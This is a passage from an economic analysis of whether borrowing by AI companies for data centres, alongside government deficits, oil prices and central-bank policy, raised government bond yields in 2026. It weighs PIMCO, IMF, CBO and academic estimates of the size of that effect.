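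The Economist warned in August 2026 that governments are betting on AI-driven growth. The research that PIMCO cites concludes that owners of American government bonds in effect have a stake in AI too, because faster productivity growth would make the debt easier to repay. Halperin thinks rapid acceleration is quite possible, but says investors aren't pricing it in for the next five or ten years, and perhaps not for the next twenty.

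If the bet on AI fails, *g* could fall before *r* does. Gopinath calculates that a stock market crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would take about 2.5 percentage points off American GDP through lower household spending alone. At a debt ratio of 100 percent, that would add about 2.5 points to the ratio within a year, before counting lost tax revenue. Interest rates would probably fall in such a recession, but cheaper new borrowing would take years to offset the increase.

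### Paying the rate without the growth

Higher interest rates spread between countries more easily than growth does. An investor who can earn an extra half point on a safe American bond will want a similar increase from France or Brazil, but the growth from AI investment goes to the countries that build the equipment or use it well.

The euro area could face higher interest rates from AI investment without getting much of the growth. Most AI investment is in the United States, followed by Japan and the rest of Asia, and 凤凰网 names ASML and Siemens as two of the few clear European winners. If AI raised France's interest rate by half a point, the government would eventually pay an extra 0.6 percent of GDP a year in interest, and it would need half a point of extra growth to offset that. Christine Lagarde said in Bangkok that the remedy for France's problems lay first in its own budget.

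A country can benefit from AI investment without having its own AI companies. Gopinath points to South Korea, which is booming because it exports chips, though she would have expected the conflict in Iran to hurt it badly. Few developing countries have an industry like that. She notes that more foreign money went to emerging and developing countries in 2025, but most of it was similar to the carry trade, in which investors borrow where rates are low and lend where they are high. Such money can leave quickly, and unlike a new factory, it doesn't directly make a country more productive.

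Grigorian (2026), in *Developing Countries Can’t Afford to Buy Their Way Into the AI Race*, argues that high public debt leaves many poorer governments little room for expensive AI industrial policies. He thinks they have a better chance if they make it easier for local firms to use existing AI tools. That costs much less than building data centres, but the gains depend on how quickly firms change how they work, while the higher interest rate applies to the next bond the government sells.

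## The case that deficits, inflation and central banks explain the rise in yields

The war with Iran pushed up government bond yields in the spring of 2026. The United States and Israel first struck Iran on 28 February, according to City AM's *IMF: Middle East war risks sparking government debt doom loop*. Iran then closed the Strait of Hormuz, through which much of the world's oil is shipped, and energy prices jumped. Reuters' *IMF warns Middle East war driving up financial stability risks* (2026) reported that by mid-April share prices worldwide had fallen 8 percent and yields had risen sharply because investors expected higher inflation.

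People who doubt the crowding-out argument say that expensive oil raised inflation, central banks raised interest rates to contain it, and investors who already worried about deficits wanted higher yields to hold long bonds. AI companies were selling record amounts of debt in the same months, which may have added a little to the upward pressure on yields.

### Yields and policy rates in 2026

In April, the ten-year yield was 4.4 percent in the United States and 3.04 percent in Germany, according to The Corner's *Debt issuance linked to investment in AI could reach $200,000 M*. The article reports that the fund manager Pictet expected the American yield to reach about 4.75 percent by 2036, but it went above 5 percent in September 2026.

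In May the thirty-year Treasury yield reached its highest level since 2007 and then eased, according to Traders Union's *AI debt boom lifts long-term U.S. Treasury yields*. Over the summer it climbed to about 5.3 percent. Commentary in Advisor Perspectives describes similar highs in Europe, Britain and Japan. The US Treasury then surprised investors by announcing that it would at least double some of its buybacks of long-term bonds.

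The Federal Reserve was slower to move. It held its policy rate at 3.5 to 3.75 percent in June and again in July, when three policymakers wanted an increase. In August its chair, Kevin Warsh, told the annual central bankers' conference at Jackson Hole that "we have work to do" unless inflation was clearly coming down fast enough. The Fed raised its rate by a quarter point in September, to between 3.75 and 4 percent, and left it there in October. The European Central Bank and the Bank of Japan also raised their rates during the year.

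Treasury yields dipped in early November, according to Federal Reserve data in 24/7 Wall St.'s *2-Year Treasury Yield Drops 12 Basis Points to 4.46% After Jobs Data* (2026). They were rising again by 1 December, when Morningstar's *U.S. Treasury Yields Rise Amid Wall Street Optimism, Fed Rate Hike Expectations* (2026) reported that investors fully expected the Fed to raise rates by another quarter point on 9 December. 第一财经's *美债价格在非农前夜冲高回落* (2026) gives the closing yields for 3 December. The next day, the government reported that employers had cut 6,000 jobs in November, whereas analysts had expected them to add 92,000. Yields slipped, but analysts still expected the Fed to raise rates, according to RYT9's *บอนด์ยีลด์ร่วง หลังสหรัฐเผยจ้างงานวูบในเดือนพ.ย* (2026).

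| US Treasury yields in 2026 | Two-year | Ten-year | Thirty-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early November | 4.46% | 4.84% | |
| 1 December | 4.77% | 4.98% | |
| 3 December | 4.86% | 5.07% | 5.42% |
| 4 December | | 5.04% | 5.39% |

Between early November and 3 December the two-year yield rose by 40 basis points and the ten-year yield by only 23. The two-year yield depends mostly on what investors expect the Fed to do, so the latest rise seems to reflect a change in those expectations. If the shortage of buyers for long bonds had suddenly worsened, the ten-year yield should have risen more than the two-year yield. Oil was still expensive, at nearly $96 a barrel on 2 December. Traders expected at least three Fed rate increases by the end of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. 10-Year Yield Hits 5.07% as Nvidia Gains Fade After Hours* (2026).

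### How the IMF and PIMCO explain the rise

The IMF largely agrees with the sceptics. It attributes the rise in yields since the war began to higher expected short-term rates and a larger term premium. It links the larger premium mainly to deficits and debt, and says AI bonds may also be adding to it. According to Yicai's account of the October report, the premium is now near the top of its historical range, especially in rich countries.

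US yields rose 51 basis points in the spring, of which PIMCO attributes 38 to expected short-term rates and 13 to the term premium. Lotfi Karoui, the strategist who wrote the analysis, concluded that the rise "isn't really about AI".

In October his colleague Marc Seidner judged that AI debt competes with government bonds but is not the dominant reason for higher yields. 凤凰网 quotes the first claim in Chinese but only paraphrases the second, which matters most to the sceptics, so his exact wording on it is uncertain. He gives no estimate there either, so AI debt could account for a twentieth of the rise or two-fifths of it and still fit his description.

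### Why the split depends on a model

The IMF and PIMCO divide a bond's yield into expected short-term rates and a term premium, but investors can observe only the total. Economists estimate expected short-term rates from past interest rates, sometimes using surveys as well, and treat the rest of the yield as the term premium. Their estimates depend heavily on how long they think a change in interest rates will last.

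If the Fed raises its rate by one percentage point and the ten-year yield rises by 0.6 points, the yield's increase has a half-life of one year in one economist's model and five years in another's.

| How fast the increase fades | Rise in expected rates, averaged over ten years | Rise in term premium |
|---|---|---|
| By half every year | 0.20 points | 0.40 points |
| By half every five years | 0.58 points | 0.02 points |

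The first economist would conclude that investors have become much more reluctant to hold long bonds, while the second would conclude that almost nothing has changed except expected Fed policy. Past data can't easily show which is right, because interest rates have made only a few long swings in the past century.

PIMCO's 13 basis points come from a single model, built by Jens Christensen and Glenn Rudebusch of the San Francisco Fed. Another model might have produced 5 basis points or 25. The Dallas Fed paper by De Vere and colleagues used three estimates of the premium, and one of its results changed direction under one of them.

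Even if PIMCO's split were exact, it wouldn't isolate the effect of AI, which could be in either part. If building data centres adds to demand and inflation, investors expect the Fed to keep its rate higher, and that effect is included in PIMCO's 38 basis points, along with the effect of oil. If AI companies' thirty-year bonds use up investors' capacity for long-term debt, the effect is in the other 13, along with that of the deficit. In later commentary, PIMCO connects the AI boom with higher policy rates and tighter financial conditions. So although the split is a good argument against the claim that AI bonds are displacing Treasuries, it does little to rebut the claim that AI investment raises interest rates.

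Inflation-protected Treasuries make it possible to split yields differently, into a real yield and expected inflation, without a model. Their payments rise with consumer prices, so their yield is the return after inflation. On 3 December the ten-year version yielded 2.93 percent and the ordinary ten-year bond 5.07 percent. The gap of about 2.1 points is roughly the inflation investors expect over the decade, and is close to the Fed's 2 percent target. Fear of lasting inflation therefore can't be the main reason yields are so high.

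Jonathan Hill, who follows inflation markets at Barclays, said something similar in June: rising real yields with fairly stable inflation expectations fit an AI investment boom, which increases demand for capital now and may ease inflation later (BNN Bloomberg, 2026). But that combination also fits an oil shock that investors trust the Fed to contain. If investors believe the Fed will keep its rate well above inflation for as long as necessary, real yields rise and expected inflation hardly moves.

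Yields on the longest bonds help distinguish between these explanations. The thirty-year inflation-protected bond yielded 3.31 percent on 3 December. Given a yield of 2.93 percent over the first ten years, that implies about 3.5 percent a year, after inflation, over the following twenty. Neither the war nor the current round of rate increases is likely to matter much in 2045. Something more permanent seems to be keeping the longest yields high, and government debt and AI investment are both possible causes. For long bonds, the sceptics' case therefore depends much more on deficits than on oil or the Fed.

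### Whether yields rose when AI companies borrowed

Long-term yields were rising before AI companies sold many bonds. In 2025, thirty-year yields rose in most OECD countries, to a median of 4.1 percent. AI companies began to sell bonds much faster only in the autumn of that year, according to MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026). The OECD's debt report, as summarised by interest.co.nz, lists concern about public finances as a key cause of the rise in yields, along with heavy bond sales and weaker demand for long-term assets.

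The events of 2026 are harder to separate. Amazon sold $37 billion of bonds on 10 March, ten days after the first strikes on Iran, so a chart would show yields and AI bond sales rising together.

Share prices fell in the spring while yields rose, which is what usually happens when oil and inflation are the problem. If optimism about AI had been pushing yields up, share prices should have risen too. By the autumn, shares and yields were moving in the same direction. A slide in technology shares sent Treasury yields down as investors looked for safety, according to Advisor Perspectives. Yields rose again at the start of December, and Once (2026), in *10-year Treasury yield pushes back above 5%*, attributed this to a rebound in shares and stronger jobs data. So the mood about AI does now affect Treasury yields from day to day, but mainly by changing how much people want a safe investment, which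 is different from AI companies taking the government's buyers.

The latest rise in yields also came as pressure from AI debt seemed to be easing. 金融界's *Pimco：随着数据中心建设热潮放缓 AI债券利差或将收窄* (2026) reported on 17 November that PIMCO believed slower data-centre construction was holding back new bond sales. Investment-grade bonds backed by data centres leased to hyperscalers yielded about 146 basis points more than the hyperscalers' own comparable bonds, down from nearly 180 in late September. The ten-year Treasury yield still rose over the following weeks.

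This is only moderate evidence against the view that new AI bonds were the main influence. Bond investors look years ahead, and Karoui expects construction to be slower and less smooth but not much smaller. If investors still expect the same total of AI bonds by 2030, a one-year delay to some of them gives little reason to accept a lower Treasury yield today.

Karoui tried to get around this problem by looking at bond sales that investors had not expected. 钛媒体's *Pimco：几无证据显示AI发债会对美国国债产生直接排挤效应* describes his findings, published in September. In six cases over the previous year, a company's existing bonds fell unusually far in price around the announcement of a new sale, a sign that its size or timing had surprised investors. If AI bonds displace Treasuries, these surprises should also affect the Treasury market, but he found very little evidence of this in Treasury yields, the term premium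 or swap spreads.

This is the most direct evidence against competition between AI bonds and Treasuries, though it covers only six cases. On 3 December, with no major bond sale in the news, the ten-year yield ended the day 7 basis points above its low. An effect of one or two basis points per sale would be very hard to detect among movements of that size, but it could add up over a year of sales. Karoui also accepts that AI investment may raise real interest rates by changing the balance between saving and investment. A study of bond announcements couldn't detect that effect, because a data centre uses the same labour and materials whether or not its financing surprises anyone.

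Ed Yardeni, a veteran Wall Street strategist, thinks AI companies' borrowing is raising Treasury yields. In an August note described by Fortune (2026), he argued that companies normally have to pay a wider spread over Treasuries when they issue many more bonds, but that demand for AI bonds was so strong that their spreads had barely widened, so Treasury yields had to rise instead. Axios' *Big Tech's borrowing binge gives Treasury bonds competition* (2026) quotes bond investors who agree, including Tony Rodriguez of the fund manager Nuveen, who says the demand for capital is "pushing up rates for everybody globally".

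Yardeni's premise is doubtful for the hyperscalers. PIMCO reported wider spreads on their long bonds in May, and MSCI found in September that many of their spreads were moving towards those of ordinary investment-grade companies. Contrary to Yardeni, MSCI concludes that AI bonds become a worse substitute for Treasuries as they become riskier, which weakens the direct competition. According to Advisor Perspectives, AI-related borrowers sold nearly a quarter of nonfinancial companies' dollar bonds in 2026, yet other companies' spreads hardly widened.

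That last fact doesn't refute Yardeni, though. If Treasury yields rise and everyone else's spread stays the same, every company pays more to borrow, which is what he predicts. Spreads can show whether investors are worried about particular borrowers, but not why Treasury yields moved.

### Countries with few AI borrowers

Yields also rose in countries whose companies sell hardly any AI bonds. The average ten-year yield in the G7, which includes France, Germany, Britain and Japan, rose by more than one percentage point between February and September. Competition for buyers in euros can't explain much of the German rise, because the hyperscalers have sold far too few euro bonds.

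Several of these countries also have domestic causes. The Bank of Japan has stopped capping long-term yields, and the IMF found that Japanese government bonds, especially long ones, had become harder to trade. In France, the causes are the budget and a divided parliament. Pictet also points to European governments' spending needs, including defence, infrastructure and the costs of ageing populations.

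The worldwide rise in yields is good evidence against purely local competition for savings, in which Amazon's bonds raise yields only where Amazon sells them. It is much weaker evidence against competition for the world's savings, because higher Treasury yields tend to raise yields elsewhere too. One would expect a global rise from an oil shock, large deficits in many countries or an American investment boom. Yicai reports that the IMF already sees such spillovers between countries, with higher yields in rich countries possibly raising the term premium in emerging ones.

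It would be more useful to compare countries with similar deficits and central bank policies but different exposure to AI debt. No two G7 countries fit that description well. The United States has the most AI borrowers, but it also has a deficit of 6.2 percent of GDP and its own central bank, so a larger rise in American yields than in German ones would have at least three possible explanations.

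### Whether governments could crowd out AI

In September Natale Labia, the chief economist of an investment firm, gave the reverse of Subacchi's warning. Labia argued that rising government debt was about to affect the AI boom through the ten-year Treasury yield, and that a decisive move above 5 percent could halt AI projects. Pictet made a milder argument in the spring, saying that high public debt was likely to compete with companies for investment financing.

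A market note quoted by Pound Sterling Live follows the same reasoning. It predicts that if investors insist on less spending, most of the cuts will come from the private sector, because "governments rarely volunteer austerity". That may well be right about the private sector as a whole, but AI companies are unlikely to be the first to cut back.

The cost of a data centre supports Krugman's point that interest matters less to AI companies than to someone putting up a building. Van Nieuwerburgh's 200-megawatt site costs $8.2 billion, of which $5.6 billion is for chips and other equipment. If the equipment lasts five years, it loses $1.12 billion of its value each year. An extra percentage point of interest on the whole $8.2 billion would add $82 million a year, about 7 percent of that loss. Home builders are more exposed to interest rates because their customers need mortgages, and the average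 thirty-year mortgage rate in the United States reached 7.5 percent in October.

What happened after September mostly supports this. Microsoft sold its $25 billion of bonds in late October, and investors still expect the five largest hyperscalers to spend more than $1.2 trillion a year over the next two years. PIMCO expects some of that spending to be smaller or later than planned, but it attributes this to limits on permits and rising costs, not the Treasury yield. Labia's prediction hasn't been fully tested, however, because the yield has stayed close to 5 percent rather than rising far above it.

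Higher yields could do more damage through the share prices of AI companies. A profit of $100 expected in ten years is worth $61 today if investors discount it at 5 percent a year, and $56 at 6 percent. Companies whose profits lie mostly in the future lose the most value, and Vamvakidis and Wu warn that higher government yields could reduce the value of AI-related assets for this reason. Companies would then raise less money from each new share they sell, and Alphabet raised almost as much from new shares as from bonds in the first half of 2026. Developers that borrow most of the cost of a data centre are also more exposed to higher yields than the hyperscalers that rent from them.

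Some of the limits on AI borrowing come from the companies' existing debts. MSCI points out that wider spreads make it more expensive for them to issue more bonds, and that banks may be nearing their limits on exposure to them. A bank that has lent a lot to Meta can stay within its limits by buying insurance against a Meta default, but the price of this insurance has risen even faster than the spreads on the bonds.

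Subacchi and Labia can both be right. Governments and AI companies both seek long-term funding, so each can raise the other's borrowing costs. Deficits can be the largest cause of high yields while AI borrowing also pushes yields up. In the note quoted by Pound Sterling Live, "a lot of paper" refers to the combined effect of large government deficits and potentially more than $1 trillion a year of AI investment.

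The causes may reinforce one another. Investors who already hold a lot of Treasuries will want a higher yield to buy Alphabet's thirty-year bonds too, so the same AI bond sale may raise yields more when deficits are large. Higher oil prices and AI investment can both add to inflation, and when the Fed raises its rate in response to their combined effect, there is no unique way to divide the increase between them.

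BNN Bloomberg describes a further loop, in which higher yields increase the government's interest bill, the government borrows more to pay it, and the extra bonds push yields up again. This loop is weak when yields change only slightly. An extra 10 basis points costs the United States about $32 billion a year after five years, or 1.5 percent of the $2.1 trillion it now borrows annually. If yields rose a full percentage point, the extra interest would eventually reach about 15 percent of annual borrowing, enough to noticeably increase the supply of Treasuries even if AI companies stopped selling bonds.

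## How large the effect on government yields could be

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) assumes that long-term interest rates rise by about 2 basis points for every percentage point that projected federal debt grows relative to GDP. The rule is about government debt, but it gives a rough idea of how far AI companies' debt could raise government yields:

1. American GDP is about $32 trillion. The House Budget Committee (2026) puts federal revenue at $5.6 trillion for the year, or 17.5 percent of GDP.
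2. AI-related debt sold worldwide in 2026 comes to roughly $500 billion, or 1.6 percent of American GDP.
3. At 2 basis points for each percentage point, yields rise by about 3 basis points.

Morgan Stanley's newer forecast of nearly $570 billion (Roytburg, 2026, *Warsh says AI hyperscalers are part of why borrowing costs are up*) implies an effect on yields closer to 4 basis points. An increase of 3 basis points would eventually cost the US government about $10 billion a year, or 1 percent of what it now spends on net interest.

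Counting only one year's debt may understate the effect, because the companies plan to keep building. The OECD expects nine hyperscalers to spend $4.1 trillion from 2026 to 2030. If they borrowed half of that, the debt would equal 6.4 percent of today's GDP and raise yields by about 13 basis points. GDP should reach about $37 trillion by 2030, and measured against that, the effect would be 11 basis points. Vanguard's more recent forecasts add up to $5.4 trillion for five companies, which would raise the estimate based on today's GDP to 17 basis points.

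### How economists arrived at 2 basis points

*New Evidence on the Interest Rate Effects of Budget Deficits and Debt* (Laubach, 2009) found that each percentage point increase in projected debt relative to GDP added 3 to 4 basis points to expected interest rates. It compared the CBO's projections of debt five years ahead with the interest rates investors expected at that time, when any current recession should be over. Comparing current debt with current rates can be misleading because in a recession tax revenue falls and debt rises while the central bank cuts rates, which can make it look as if more debt makes borrowing cheaper.

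Later researchers have used his method with newer data. In a CBO working paper, *Revisiting the Relationship Between Debt and Long-Term Interest Rates*, Schafer (2024) gives the agency's estimate as 2 basis points and extends the data behind it to 2023. Gimbel (2026) applied the same rule to ten-year Treasuries in Senate testimony in March. Plante, Richter and Zubairy, writing for the Dallas Fed, estimate 3 basis points.

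Projected debt tends to change along with other slow influences on interest rates, such as an ageing population, and the method can mistake their effects for those of debt. Bhatt, Diercks and colleagues (2026), in *The Causal Effect of Debt on Interest Rates*, a Federal Reserve staff paper, avoid this problem by studying the night of 5 January 2021, when two runoff elections in Georgia decided which party would control the US Senate. Investment banks expected about $900 billion of extra pandemic spending if the Democrats won both seats, and none if they didn't. Betting markets gave the Democrats an even chance of winning both, so their victory raised expected borrowing by $450 billion, or 2.1 percent of GDP, within hours.

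The ten-year Treasury yield rose by about 10 basis points in a day. For the yield after inflation, Bhatt and colleagues found an effect of 3 to 4 basis points for each percentage point of debt, most of it in the term premium. They got similar results from yields recorded every five minutes up to noon the next day, before the attack on the Capitol. But this was a single event, and the Fed was buying large amounts of Treasuries at the time.

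Bhatt and colleagues also cite Bi, Phillot and Zubairy, who studied Treasury auction announcements and found that a percentage point of debt adds 1.5 basis points to the ten-year term premium. A study of elections outside the United States found slightly larger effects than the Georgia study did.

| Study | Basis points per percentage point of debt to GDP | Effect of $500 billion of AI debt | Effect of $2.05 trillion |
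|---|---|---|---|
| Bi, Phillot and Zubairy (term premium only) | 1.5 | 2 | 10 |
| CBO | 2 | 3 | 13 |
| Plante, Richter and Zubairy | 3 | 5 | 19 |
| Laubach; Bhatt and colleagues | 3–4 | 5–6 | 19–26 |

### The estimate beside the actual rise

The average ten-year yield of the G7 countries rose by more than 100 basis points between February and September 2026. Under the CBO's rule, one year of AI companies' borrowing would account for about 3 percent of that rise, and five years of borrowing would account for about an eighth.

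Other measures of the rise are smaller. *Bessent and the Bonds* (Krugman, 2026) cites the think tank Bruegel's finding that thirty-year yields in six large economies rose by 45 to 79 basis points in the six months to 28 August, including 58 in the United States. Thirteen basis points would be more than a fifth of the US rise.

The choice between 3 and 13 depends on how far ahead investors look. In the Georgia case, yields moved before the Treasury had sold any extra bonds. Investors may likewise have raised yields in 2026 because of AI bonds they expect in 2029.

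If investors do look that far ahead, they had already allowed for much of the borrowing by February, and only news since then could have pushed yields up further. Forecasts of AI spending to 2030 have grown by at least $1.3 trillion since the OECD made its projection. If the companies borrow half of that, expected debt rises by 2 percent of GDP, which adds about 4 basis points to yields under the CBO's rule. The rule therefore implies a small effect on yields during 2026 whether or not investors look that far ahead. The 13 basis points make more sense as an estimate of how much AI borrowing has added to yields since the boom began.

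### Why the rule may not fit AI debt

The rule could understate the effect because AI companies sell much longer bonds than the government does. About a third of federal debt falls due within a year, while much of the hyperscalers' debt runs for thirty or forty years. Central banks are also now reducing their bond holdings, but Schafer's data, which run to 2023, include years when they were buying. The rule also leaves out the swaps that data-centre owners use to fix their interest rates and the AI investment that companies pay for from profits.

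However, part of the rule shouldn't apply to AI debt. Investors accept a lower yield on Treasuries because they can sell them or borrow against them at any time. When the government sells more Treasuries, this convenience becomes less scarce and investors pay less for it, so yields rise. Alphabet's bonds don't offer the same convenience, so selling more of them does little to raise Treasury yields in this way.

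AI bonds may also replace other borrowers' bonds. The OECD reports that in 2025, bonds with maturities of more than ten years made up the smallest share of government issuance since 2009 and the smallest share of company issuance on record. Financial companies' share of issuance has also fallen to its lowest in at least ten years, according to JRJ, but this is weaker evidence. A smaller share of a growing market needn't mean fewer bonds, and replacing a bank's bond with a hyperscaler's can add duration, as De Vere and colleagues argue.

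AI companies borrow from the whole world, where government and company bonds total $109 trillion, more than three times American GDP, according to the OECD's *Global Debt Report 2026* (2026). Dividing the companies' debt by American GDP is still reasonable, because the US Treasury borrows from the whole world too and the CBO's 2 basis points already reflect the debt that foreigners buy. This method is less suitable for the bonds that Amazon and Alphabet sell in euros or sterling, since these spread some of the pressure to markets where the Treasury doesn't borrow.

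### What central banks' bond purchases suggest

Central banks' bond purchases offer a way to account for the maturity of AI companies' bonds. When the Fed bought long bonds after the 2008 financial crisis, it reduced the interest-rate risk that investors held, and yields fell. When AI companies sell long bonds, they add to that risk, so the effect should be roughly the same in reverse.

Gagnon, Raskin and colleagues (2011) estimated in *The Financial Market Effects of the Federal Reserve's Large-Scale Asset Purchases* that the Fed's first round of purchases lowered the ten-year term premium by 30 to 100 basis points. The Fed bought about $1.7 trillion of bonds, but most were mortgage bonds with short durations. The purchases carried the same interest-rate risk as roughly $850 billion of ten-year bonds, or 6 percent of American GDP at the time. The estimate therefore implies a fall of 5 to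 17 basis points for each percentage point of GDP in ten-year bonds.

De Vere and colleagues convert $300 billion of AI bonds into as much as $360 billion of ten-year equivalents. At the same ratio, the $368 billion that hyperscalers and data-centre developers had sold by late October comes to about $440 billion, or 1.4 percent of GDP. The effect on government yields would then be 7 to 23 basis points.

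*Monetary Policy at the Zero Lower Bound* (Williams 2014) gives a narrower range. Williams read the research as showing that $600 billion of Fed purchases lowers the ten-year yield by 15 to 25 basis points. If those purchases are treated as about $400 billion of ten-year equivalents in the 2010 economy, the AI bonds would raise the yield by 8 to 13 basis points.

| Evidence | AI bonds only ($440 billion of ten-year equivalents) | Bonds plus a year of swaps ($640 billion) |
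|---|---|---|
| Williams | 8–13 basis points | 12–19 basis points |
| Gagnon and colleagues | 7–23 basis points | 10–33 basis points |

The right-hand column assumes that swaps add $50 billion of ten-year equivalents every quarter, which is hard to reconcile with the known amount of private credit.

These estimates are several times the 3 basis points from the CBO's rule. The length of the bonds explains only part of the gap. If an average dollar of federal debt carries 60 percent of the interest-rate risk of a ten-year bond, adjusting the CBO's rule for duration raises its estimate for the AI bonds to about 5 basis points.

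The rest probably reflects conditions in 2009, when few investors were willing to take risks, so each Fed purchase had an unusually large effect. Investors also took the announcements as a sign that the Fed meant to keep short-term rates low for years, which lowered yields separately from the purchases themselves. Bhatt and colleagues note that estimates of how such purchases affect financial markets vary widely.

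PIMCO's figures suggest that the top of the range is too high. Morgan Stanley counted nearly $236 billion of AI-related debt sold by the end of May. If all of it had been in long bonds, the highest estimate from Gagnon and colleagues would put the effect at 15 basis points. But PIMCO estimates that the term premium on ten-year Treasuries rose by only 13 basis points in total between late February and late May, and deficits presumably account for some of that. The lower half of the range is easier to believe, unless PIMCO's model greatly underestimates the premium.

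### Counting the investment that companies pay for in cash

None of these estimates includes data centres that companies pay for out of profits. If the argument that AI raises interest rates for everyone is right, these data centres matter as much as those built with borrowed money.

Extra AI investment can be treated like a government deficit of the same size, because both use saving that someone else could have borrowed. Laubach estimated that each percentage point of GDP added to the projected deficit raises long-term rates by about 25 basis points. This is far more than the 3 to 4 basis points for each percentage point added to debt, because a deficit expected in five years' time will probably continue and add to the debt every year. Analysts forecast that capital spending by the five largest hyperscalers will rise by 1.7 percent of GDP between 2024 and 2026. On Laubach's estimate, a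 deficit increase of that size would raise long-term rates by about 43 basis points.

That figure is close to an upper limit because it assumes that the spending stays at its new level and that no other spending falls to offset it. If housing was going to be weak anyway, AI companies used savings that home builders no longer needed, and the effect could be close to zero.

The small rise in Swiss yields makes a very large worldwide effect hard to defend. Switzerland's ten-year yield rose by only 10 to 15 basis points between January and early September, against about 30 in Canada and Sweden and 50 in Germany, according to the Institute for European Policymaking's *The Global Bond Sell-Off is Becoming a Fiscal Reckoning*. Swiss savers can buy American bonds, so a worldwide shortage of saving should raise Swiss yields as well. If AI had added 43 basis points everywhere in 2026, something else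 must have pushed Swiss yields down by about 30. Low Swiss inflation may have done some of that, and part of the AI effect would have come before 2026.

Krugman, who considers the AI boom the main cause of the rise, gives no figure. He points out that long-term rates were even higher during the technology boom of the late 1990s, although inflation was low and the US government had a budget surplus. This shows that rates can be high without a deficit, but it is weaker evidence of how much a technology boom adds to them, because rates had been higher still in the 1980s and were falling.

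### A third of the growth in bond sales

In JRJ's data, AI companies account for about a third of the increase in the world's bond sales in 2026. The data leave out most regular government auctions, which helps explain how such a large share is compatible with an effect of only a few basis points on government yields. Total sales reached $6.61 trillion by late October, 15 percent more than a year earlier, an increase of about $860 billion. Hyperscalers and data-centre developers sold nearly $368 billion, more than six times as much as in the same period of 2025, so they contributed over $300 billion of the increase. Governments contributed about half as much to the increase.

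| Measure | AI companies' share |
|---|---|
| Increase in the world's bond sales, 2025 to 2026 | About a third |
| All bond sales in the same data, to late October 2026 | 5.6% |
| Company bonds outstanding at the end of 2025 ($36.4 trillion) | 1.0% |
| Government and company bonds outstanding ($109 trillion) | 0.3% |

The last two rows compare the $368 billion with the stock of existing bonds. Le Monde Économique's *Bond Markets at the Crossroads of AI and Public Debt* gives another large share, 18 percent of the world's investment-grade issuance in the first half of 2026, up from barely 1 percent in 2024. Like the IMF's 10 percent, that must be a share of only company bonds.

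Both the large shares and the small ones are correct, because a borrower can add a lot to the stock of debt without adding to the growth in annual debt sales. A government that borrows $2 trillion every year contributes nothing to that growth, but investors have to hold another $2 trillion of its debt each year. A company whose annual borrowing rises from $50 billion to $350 billion contributes $300 billion to the growth, though investors have to hold only $350 billion more of its debt that year.

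The Financial Times' Alphaville blog found the same pattern in duration. *Big Tech Debt and UST Yields* (ACEMAXX-ANALYTICS, 2026), a newsletter that paraphrases the blog's analysis, reports that hyperscalers account for about half of the change in the gross supply of duration since 2025. But the Treasury market is growing faster than the corporate bond market, and the blog concludes that AI borrowing is too small to be the main reason for higher Treasury yields.

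The stock of debt matters more for the level of yields. Someone has to own every existing bond, and yields settle where investors are willing to own them all. This is why the CBO's rule uses total debt rather than the change in annual borrowing. The growth in sales matters more over weeks or months, because pension funds and insurers take time to approve new borrowers and rearrange their holdings. When several large sales come close together, yields may therefore rise by more than the rule implies and then fall back.

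### The Treasury's buybacks

On 19 August 2026, after the thirty-year Treasury yield had reached its highest level in 19 years, the US Treasury said it would buy back more of its long-term bonds. It had published its buyback schedule for the quarter only two weeks earlier (National Mortgage News, *Bessent deploys debt buybacks in sign of concern over yield rise*, 2026). Between 9 September and 4 November, it would raise the maximum for each purchase of bonds with ten to thirty years left to maturity from $2 billion to at least $4 billion (Cox, *Treasury doubles debt buybacks as Bessent moves to steady bond market*, CNBC, 2026).

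A buyback changes the length of the government's debt more than its size. The Treasury could pay for it by selling short-term debt or by drawing on its cash account, which it would later have to refill by borrowing (Patterson and Mallaby, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, Council on Foreign Relations podcast). Investors end up with fewer long bonds, much as they did when the Fed was buying. Meanwhile, the Treasury went on selling new long bonds. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent confirmed that auctions would continue as scheduled (Revell, 2026, *Bessent says Treasury auctions will continue as usual despite expanded buyback program*).

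The extra purchases were small compared with AI companies' bond sales. If the Treasury bought the new minimum of $4 billion twice a week for all eight weeks, it would take an extra $32 billion of long bonds off the market. Microsoft's October sale and Amazon's sterling bonds together added almost as much. Removing $32 billion of long bonds should lower yields by 1 to 3 basis points, based on estimates from Gagnon and colleagues.

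Yields fell by more than that on the day, with the ten-year yield down 6 basis points and the thirty-year down 9. Krishna Guha of Evercore ISI, an investment bank, thought the announcement might make investors wary of betting against bonds, in case the Treasury surprised them again, but said it did nothing about the "tidal wave of hyperscaler debt" or the deficit. By 21 August long-term yields were higher than before the announcement, according to Euronews' *US Treasury vows bigger buybacks after bond yields erased relief rally* (2026), and Bessent was hinting at larger purchases. Policy Center for the New South's *Benign or Malign?* (2026) quotes a Nomura strategist who considered the buybacks inadequate.

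The episode is also a reason to be cautious about the Georgia study. Bhatt and colleagues measured yields over a day or two, and a move of similar size in August disappeared within two days. But other methods give numbers similar to the Georgia estimate, which makes it more trustworthy.

### Whether officials blamed AI debt

The Treasury said the buybacks were for "greater liquidity support", meaning that it wanted to make older long bonds easier to trade. It didn't mention AI in the announcement.

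*Wall Street used to worry that too much U.S. debt would crowd* (Ma, 2026) quotes Bessent as saying that much of the AI companies' bond issuance was "almost yield-agnostic", because they expected such high returns from AI that they hardly cared what interest rate they paid. According to Mallaby, Bessent also suggested that the companies sell more medium-term bonds and fewer long-term ones. That would make sense only if he thought their long-term bonds were competing with the government's.

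On 16 September, when the ten-year yield had just reached 5 percent, Fed chair Kevin Warsh was asked why it had risen. He attributed part of the increase to hyperscalers raising money, saying that "the competition for capital is real." He also cited a stronger economy and the war with Iran. Roytburg notes that he left out the federal deficit, which most bond investors would have named.

Neither man is neutral. Warsh avoids commenting on the budget because he thinks the Fed should leave it to Congress, so we can infer little from his silence about how important deficits are. Bessent is responsible for selling the government's debt, and Mallaby complains that Bessent implicitly blames companies for a problem that the government's own borrowing has caused. By 28 October Bessent had a different explanation, telling CNBC that the Fed's rate cuts before the 2024 election were partly to blame for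 high ten-year yields and that he didn't see AI financing as a problem at all. The remark about AI financing concerned whether AI borrowers could repay their debts, so he could still believe that their bonds push up Treasury yields.

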